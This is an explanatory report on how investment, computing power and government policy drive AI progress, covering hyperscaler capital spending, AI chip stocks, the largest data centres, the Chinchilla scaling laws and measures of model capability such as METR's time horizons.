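# Compute, capital and national security as drivers of AI development through the 2030s

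## How money, computing power and state interest are expected to drive AI

Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running enormous calculations on specialised chips. This is expensive, so many forecasts of AI for the late 2020s and the 2030s start from money. Capital buys the chips, buildings and electricity that supply computing power, which together with better methods produces more capable systems. These systems earn revenue, which attracts more capital. Governments also come to value them as a source of military and economic strength, which leads to state action. The cycle then repeats on a larger scale.

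Versions of this reasoning appear in business, economics and security writing. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, describes it as a business model in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). She writes that compute improves models, better models widen adoption, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI trends, turns the same loop into an economic simulation. One part converts investment into computing resources, another converts those into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and a third converts that into economic output, some of which the economy reinvests in AI. *GATE* has a single planner and no rival states, but the security literature does cover competition between states. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank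 CNAS, argues that the country with the strongest computing base will have a self-reinforcing lead that others find harder and harder to close.

Every step here is a separate claim, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

### From capital to compute

*Compute* means the computing work done to build or run AI systems, or the hardware available to do it. The unit of work is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 trillion trillion operations. A single Nvidia H100, the chip the industry now uses as a standard for comparison, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At that rate, one H100 would take more than 650 years to do the computation used to train GPT-4.

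Developers own many kinds of chips, so analysts convert a mixed stock into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's* (2026) compares chips by their peak rates of 8-bit operations. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million or so, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

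*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The biggest spenders are the *hyperscalers*, companies that own very large cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. *Free cash flow* is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex. If a company's operations bring in $150 billion a year and it spends $120 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is $30 billion. If it raises capex to $170 billion, it has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to cover the $20 billion gap.

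When the inputs needed for compute are scarce, more capital may raise their prices more than it raises capacity. *GATE* represents this with "adjustment costs", which make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. Chips also provide no computing power until someone installs and powers them. Epoch AI warns that its chip statistics count hardware sold, at its rated speed, which can differ considerably from the computing power buyers actually get.

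### From compute to capability

*Training* builds a model from data, and *inference* runs the finished model to answer or act. Asking a chatbot a question triggers inference, usually months after the main training run ended. Both need chips, so a developer must split its supply between improving the next model and serving customers with the current one. A *frontier model* is one at or near the best general capability available at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

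*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute) and adds that all three need skilled people. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new technique trains an equally good model with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, so ten times the FLOP with methods three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute.

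Forecasts often measure AI capability by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take much less than an hour or much longer.

Researchers have found regular relationships between compute and model performance, known as scaling laws, but more compute can still fail to produce more capability, most obviously for lack of data. *GATE* does not model data availability, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that language models have so far learned mainly from material that humans had already produced, whereas scientists and inventors have to gather new observations from the world. If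 future progress depends on slow experiments, more chips will not speed them up. Conversely, Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised systems perform impressively with far less compute than frontier models use, so a shortage of compute does not rule out every capability that matters.

### From capability to revenue, strategic value and more capital

A better model earns more only if customers will pay for the improvement, and prices in this market fall quickly. PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that didn't improve its product would need usage to grow more than tenfold each year to increase its revenue. AI companies respond that demand grows by more than prices fall, and that customers move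 up to better models. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that as useful intelligence becomes cheaper, more work becomes worth doing. This argument rests on a prediction about demand that OpenAI has an obvious interest in investors accepting.

A lead in AI has little strategic value if rivals can copy it within months. CNAS concedes that technical knowledge is hard to contain, and cites DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released a little over four months after OpenAI's comparable o1. R1 is also an *open-weight model*, meaning its trained parameters are published for anyone to run. A state that downloads such a model gets its capabilities without paying to train it, but still needs chips to run it for many users. CNAS bases its case for American compute partly on that need for chips.

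The next step is reinvestment, which returns capital to the start of the chain. Altman, in the same remarks, sees "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* observes that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain and soon impossible, but grants that investment showed no sign of slowing in late 2025. The two positions are compatible. Optimists and sceptics disagree about when the growth has to stop and how capable AI will be by then.

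Some forecasters expect *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If it worked well enough, capability could rise quickly even on a flat budget. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped engineers optimise the software that serves its models, which cut serving costs by 20%. This is a small step towards recursive self-improvement, since people directed the work and it made existing models cheaper to run. The full version would require AI systems to design better successors repeatedly.

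### The compute identity

The link between money and training compute has an exact form. *Price-performance* is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, in constant dollars, but it is roughly 200 times as fast, so by the estimate of Epoch AI a dollar spent on it buys about 37 times as much performance. The compute in a training run equals the dollars spent on the run multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar delivers. It follows that

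**growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance.**

"Spending" here means the share of a computing cluster's cost that Epoch AI assigns to the time a training run uses it, not the whole price of the data centre. If a $1 billion cluster lasts four years and is used for three months to train one model, that model's share is about $60 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, and that training costs rise about 3.5 times a year. The ratio implies that price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, improves about 1.4 times a year. Measured by logarithms, because the two factors multiply, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute and price-performance for 22%. Over five years at these rates, spending would rise about 525-fold and price-performance about 6-fold.

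A comparison of two actual models gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $40 million, while training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $500 million. Compute rose about 24 times and cost rose 12.5 times, so FLOP per dollar rose about 1.9 times in a little over two years, or 1.3 times a year. This is a rough check because the dollar figures are heavily rounded.

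The implied 1.4 is consistent with chip price data. From sales and prices of 24 chips, Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The spending figure is less certain. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown only 2.4 times a year since 2016. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would imply that price-performance doubles every year, which is faster than the chip data allow. The mismatch probably arises because the two series cover different years and different sets of models. Even at the lower figure, spending would account for a little over half of the growth in compute.

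Growth in training compute depends largely on spending. Epoch AI splits the growth since 2018 into more chips per run (1.69 times a year), longer runs (1.53 times) and faster chips (1.41 times). Developers have to pay for the extra chips and the longer runs, which together account for almost three quarters of the growth. A company can also triple its budget in a year if its investors agree, but it has to wait for chip designers to deliver the next generation. If budgets froze and price-performance kept rising 1.4 times a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take six or seven years, compared with less than a year and a half on the present trend.

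Growth in spending, the larger driver of growth in training compute, will have to slow before the middle of the 2030s, whatever happens to AI. If costs rose 3.5 times a year, a training run that cost $500 million in 2025 would cost about $260 billion in 2030 and $138 trillion in 2035, more than the whole world economy now produces in a year. Longer runs can make up for little of the slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months stops making economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

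The identity also covers only part of the chain, because it describes single training runs and leaves out algorithmic efficiency. A March 2026 analysis by Denain and Wu, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, finds that final training runs take up a minority of developers' spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 6. At the central estimate, better methods add nearly as much to effective compute each year as higher spending does. Money has the larger effect on physical compute, but whether it also has the larger effect on capability depends on where better methods come from, especially how many expensive experiments it takes to find them.

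### Three ways a state can act on the chain

A government can be a *funder and customer*, adding capital at the start of the chain or revenue further along. It may keep paying when private investors would not, because it wants security more than profit. China's state-owned chip investment fund, which CNAS puts at close to $100 billion, provides capital, while a defence ministry that buys access to a model provides revenue. Sastry and colleagues also include subsidies that give researchers outside the big technology companies access to compute. These subsidies change who builds AI more than how much is built.

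A government can also be a *provider of land, power and permits*. This may cost the treasury little and still matter a great deal, because developers cannot turn money into compute without a site and electricity. CNAS says permitting rules and energy shortages are holding back American developers, and warns that countries with spare energy, ready capital and flexible rules could build faster.

Finally, a government can be a *source of limits*. *Export controls* forbid the sale of goods, here advanced chips and chip-making tools, to certain countries or require a licence for it. The United States has applied them to AI chips bound for China since 2022. Governments can also limit their own country's developers. Sastry and colleagues discuss a physical restriction on how chips connect to one another, which would cap the size of the clusters a buyer could assemble. They explain that compute suits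 such rules because large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to hand over chips, regulators can count chips, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy. Limits can still fail, for example through smuggling or the growth of rival suppliers.

A strong security interest does not by itself determine which of these a government will choose, and a government can do several at once or change course quickly. In January 2025 the United States announced caps on chip exports to most countries. By May it was negotiating to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, and it has since rescinded the caps. Predicting only that states will "get involved" therefore leaves open whether AI development will speed up or slow down.

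### Which evidence bears on which link

Measured trends in spending and chip sales help show how capital becomes compute, and engineering studies of power and chip supply estimate how much more compute could be added. Experiments and statistical work on scaling test whether more compute produces more capable AI. Export controls on China provide a harder test, because they reduced the country's access to chips while its developers kept working. Company accounts show whether capability earns revenue and whether that revenue could pay for the next round of building. Growth models combine the economic steps into one loop and calculate the results, which are only as reliable as the values put into the models. Laws, budgets and contracts record what states have done. There is little direct measurement of whether capable AI turns into national power, so researchers rely on strategic analysis and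 historical comparison, and use scenarios and war games to explore how governments might react. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect people's judgements about the whole chain, and the record of earlier forecasts gives some indication of how reliable those judgements are.

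## The measured growth of AI spending and computing capacity

No single body records how much computing power the AI industry has. The most reliable figures are the spending totals that listed companies report, and analysts estimate the rest from chip sales, satellite images, building permits and leaked or disclosed budgets. Most estimates of physical capacity come from Epoch AI, and many share the same inputs, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

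### Capital expenditure

The four big hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally of the companies' quarterly results. The tally also puts that quarter at 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Hyperscaler capex grew by about 70% in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026), which implies a little over $400 billion for that year. The companies' guidance for 2026 adds up to between $720 billion and $740 billion.

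| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion (the remainder) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The company statements that Fitzgerald quotes match the table. Amazon told investors to expect about $220 billion in cash capex, and Alphabet reported $51.4 billion for the quarter and left its range for the year unchanged. But the quarterly and yearly figures are not quite consistent. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so the guidance leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter. Alphabet and Meta would have to spend $112–132 billion of that to reach their ranges, leaving a little over $90 billion for Amazon and Microsoft,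 which together spent about $124 billion in the third quarter.

Amazon seems unlikely to suddenly cut its spending by a quarter, especially as it plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The mismatch is probably because Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for the company includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. On his wider definition, the 2026 total may well exceed the guidance.

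Capex is also a loose measure of spending on AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex, and Alphabet spent about 35% of its technical investment on data centres rather than on servers and networking. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the money secures future capacity through leases and power contracts, or maintains existing systems. But capex can miss capacity that a company arranges for others to build. Meta is taking only a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029.

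National accounts, a broader measure, also show rapid growth. American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### The stock of AI chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many of each chip they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, it starts from reported revenue and divides it among chip models. For Google's TPUs, it relies partly on the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. Most of the 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its main product lines, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

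By this method, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Fewer were running by then, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The series does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this has little effect on the total while most of the chips are under two years old.

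The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off the first rush of orders. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between product generations, because Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. That equals a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the total above 50 million.

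Ownership of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Higher prices or more capacity?

Some of the extra spending pays for more expensive components. According to the May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. If the cost of all the other components had stayed the same, that shift would mean total component cost rose by 30%.

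Some of that rise reflects the extra memory in newer chips rather than inflation. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so they don't count this memory. Epoch AI has a separate measure, which includes memory and the connections between chips, of how much work chips can do when running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps). That measure grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. At least part of the money spent on memory therefore bought useful capacity that the main series leaves out.

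A rough calculation suggests that most of the growth in spending has bought more computing capacity. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, spending on chips must grow about 1.7 times a year for new computing capacity to grow 2.5 times a year. Hyperscaler capex grew at about that rate in 2025. If rising prices had absorbed most of the money, capacity would have grown much more slowly.

In the latest figures, capex rose 84% in a year. If new capacity is still growing 2.5 times a year, each dollar of capex buys only about 36% more computing speed than a year earlier, rather than 49%. Higher memory prices could explain the difference, as could a shift in spending towards land and buildings, but the margins of error are also wide enough to account for all of it.

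Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% so far that year. A developer that tripled its rental budget and paid 30% more per hour would get only 2.3 times as many hours. The effect is probably smaller for companies with long contracts at older prices, and newer chips also do more work per hour.

### The largest data centres

Outsiders can check some of this capacity. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, then studies satellite images. Where it knows the type and number of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Otherwise it infers the power from the cooling equipment visible on the site, which is less reliable. Both methods estimate the site's *IT power*, the power its computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of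 the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Colossus 2, the largest known site, had an estimated 1,246 megawatts of IT power in late November 2026. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, second at 1,037 megawatts. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, which serves OpenAI, is third at 824 megawatts. The order of the top two is uncertain. New Carlisle ranked first in early November, when the estimate for Colossus 2 was 946 megawatts. If the current estimate for Colossus 2 is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, its true capacity could be anywhere from about 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

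The growth trend is much clearer than the ranking of sites. Epoch AI reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Each year, power at the largest site grows about 2.3 times and compute about 3.3 times, so each watt delivers roughly 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. The newest record fits this trend. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, Colossus 1 led in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 26 months later Colossus 2 has almost 15 times as many, a doubling every 6.8 months. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites held the record in between, so the growth does not depend on one unusually aggressive builder.

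Epoch AI's database now covers 99 sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. A site's average draw is typically 60–80% of its capacity. The database is far from complete, and smaller sites are harder to find. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the database's 86 sites at the time covered 44% of the world's AI compute.

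Estimates of a data center's compute depend on which chips it is assumed to contain, so they can change a lot even when the power estimate barely does. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut its estimate of the compute at Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 after changing the assumed mix of chips, while the power estimate fell by only 1%. Projections are even less reliable. A week earlier, Epoch AI had cut its estimate of the planned compute at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

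Announced projects are a poor measure of existing capacity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists more than 350 data center campuses of over 100 megawatts that developers have announced since early 2021. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

### Which developers use the compute

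OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so ownership figures are a poor guide to who is building frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% interval |
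|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together account for about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is 22% of the world total if 16 million were running and 30% if only 12 million were, consistent with Epoch AI's May estimate of 20–30%. Adding the laboratories inside Google and Meta raises the share to between 38% and 51%. Much of the remainder probably serves cloud customers, smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and the recommender systems that choose advertisements and posts. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between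 these uses and its frontier laboratory.

The OpenAI estimate has the best support. The company disclosed that it was using 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, which implies that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also divides OpenAI's reported cloud bill by rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the first result. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000. Both probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to about a quarter.

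The Anthropic figure rests largely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of what OpenAI had. OpenAI is not a neutral source, and reported spending suggests a wider gap. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI suggests that much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its Amazon and Google chips cost less to rent. The estimate of over a million H100-equivalents has some physical support, since the Indiana campus alone held about 470,000 at the end of 2025 and Anthropic was renting many more elsewhere.

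Anthropic has since been catching up in spending. It paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than triple the roughly $3 billion reported for the first quarter. In all of 2023, it paid $433 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion in 2026, three times its 2025 bill.

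Adding these sums to hyperscaler capex would count much of the same hardware twice, because a developer's rent helps pay for chips that a cloud company has already bought.

### Research, final training runs and the gap in the 2026 data

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half to serve customers, after giving research and development the larger share in 2024. Anthropic put most of its 2025 compute budget into research and training. Final training runs use a minority of research compute, so a developer could train a much larger model without a larger budget by moving chips from experiments to the final run. It could also double its research compute without making its final runs any larger.

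Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. This estimate covers only final training runs. The largest models now take about 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2020. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of frontier models of all kinds found growth of 4.2 times a year after 2018, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9, so the rate depends somewhat on the models and years an analyst chooses.

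The most recent data in this series is weak. Analysts can calculate a model's training compute if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers of closed models now rarely publish these figures, and Epoch AI says its data on those models is limited after early 2025. The largest training run it can estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. If the largest run grew 5 times a year from then, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but nobody outside the companies knows whether a run of that size has taken place.

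The hardware for such a run exists. Colossus 2 could complete it in a little over three months if all of it trained one model at a third of its rated speed. But Colossus 2 reached its present size only in November, and SpaceXAI shares it with other users, including Anthropic. Several developers could also have spread a run of this size across more than one site. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025, but its final training runs could have either kept to the trend or fallen well behind it. Growth in training compute could have slowed since the middle of 2025 without any public data series showing it.

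## Experiments and statistics on what more compute buys

The cleanest evidence that compute improves AI models comes from experiments on small ones, because researchers can train hundreds of them and change one input at a time. Nobody can do this with the largest models, where a single run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so analysts have to compare systems that differ in size, data, methods and age all at once.

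### The original scaling experiments

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Loss fell along a smooth curve, known as a power law, as they increased model size, data or compute, provided the other two weren't limiting the model. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. By their formula, ten times as much compute cuts it by about 11%. They saw no departure from the curve in their largest runs, but noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero.

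Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training length and schedule of step sizes for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

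Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher.

They also fitted a formula to their results:

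**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with C ≈ 6ND**

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute in FLOP. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size and the third is for limited data. Their sum is the *reducible loss*. The 6 arises because a model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it.

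The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to a run with 100 times the compute, with the increase split equally between a larger model and more data.

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute (C) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
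| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Reducible loss | about 0.25 | about 0.12 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A hundredfold increase in compute, which takes a little under three years at fivefold annual growth, halves the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only 6%. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%.

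Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the Hoffmann paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Rounding caused part of the poor fit, and Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early. With the corrected constants, reducible loss in the example falls from about 0.16 to 0.07, so the broad conclusion still holds.

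The re-fit also removed an inconsistency. Hoffmann's formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that the best ratio barely changes with scale, because it depends on compute only through the difference between α and β, which is close to zero. With the corrected exponents, 100 times the compute changes the ratio by about 11%.

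Extrapolation is a bigger problem than the exact constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann's formula describes the original data well but becomes less accurate the further a run's size exceeds those used to fit it. Hoffmann's experiments with fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the enlarged run in the table would use about 20,000 times as much.

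Developers also have good reason to ignore the ideal ratio. It minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower per token for a smaller model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, developers train small models on far more data than the ideal ratio implies to keep running costs low.

### From lower loss to useful skill

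Loss is an average over all tokens, many of them easy to predict, whereas users want whole tasks done correctly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of its attempts, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make a nearly useless system useful, but it may make no difference if the task was already easy or is still far too hard.

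Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure skill more directly, but scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. While models fail almost every question or task, the score doesn't show how close they are to succeeding, and once they pass almost all of them, it can't show further progress.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then choose the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test that anchors the scale at zero, the predicted score is 83% for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and 93% for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. The gap is small because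 the test is too easy, but much harder benchmarks separate the two models clearly.

Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer, appeared. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. The acceleration may have started slightly earlier. Ho and colleagues used a statistical test to date it to April 2024, and found that progress was nearly twice as fast afterwards. However, the test isn't very reliable, since it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

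METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, METR pays software engineers to attempt a set of tasks and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks several times and fits a curve for how each model's success rate declines as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

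The index and the time horizon broadly agree. Ho and colleagues predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They estimate GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, the same as METR's own estimate. Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons from compute.

### The limits of the time-horizon chart

By early 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer, and METR reported in March that none took more than 30 hours. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the suite, few tasks remain that could show the limit of its ability. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with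 an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR warns on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

METR added its last point to the old chart in May 2026 and published a new suite in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update's title describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold in Kwa and colleagues' original trend.

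The time units make the trend look more exact than it is. In March, METR calculated that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the old data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This makes the growth from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to OpenAI's o1 (about 40 minutes) less significant, but affects later gains less.

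Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Dividing the credit between compute and methods

Frontier models have improved because developers use more compute and use it better. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold, and some other estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold. If capability depends on effective compute, and physical training compute grows fivefold a year, progress divides between compute and algorithmic efficiency as follows.

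| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of growth in effective compute due to better methods |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 41% |
| 6 times | 53% |
| 16 times | 63% |
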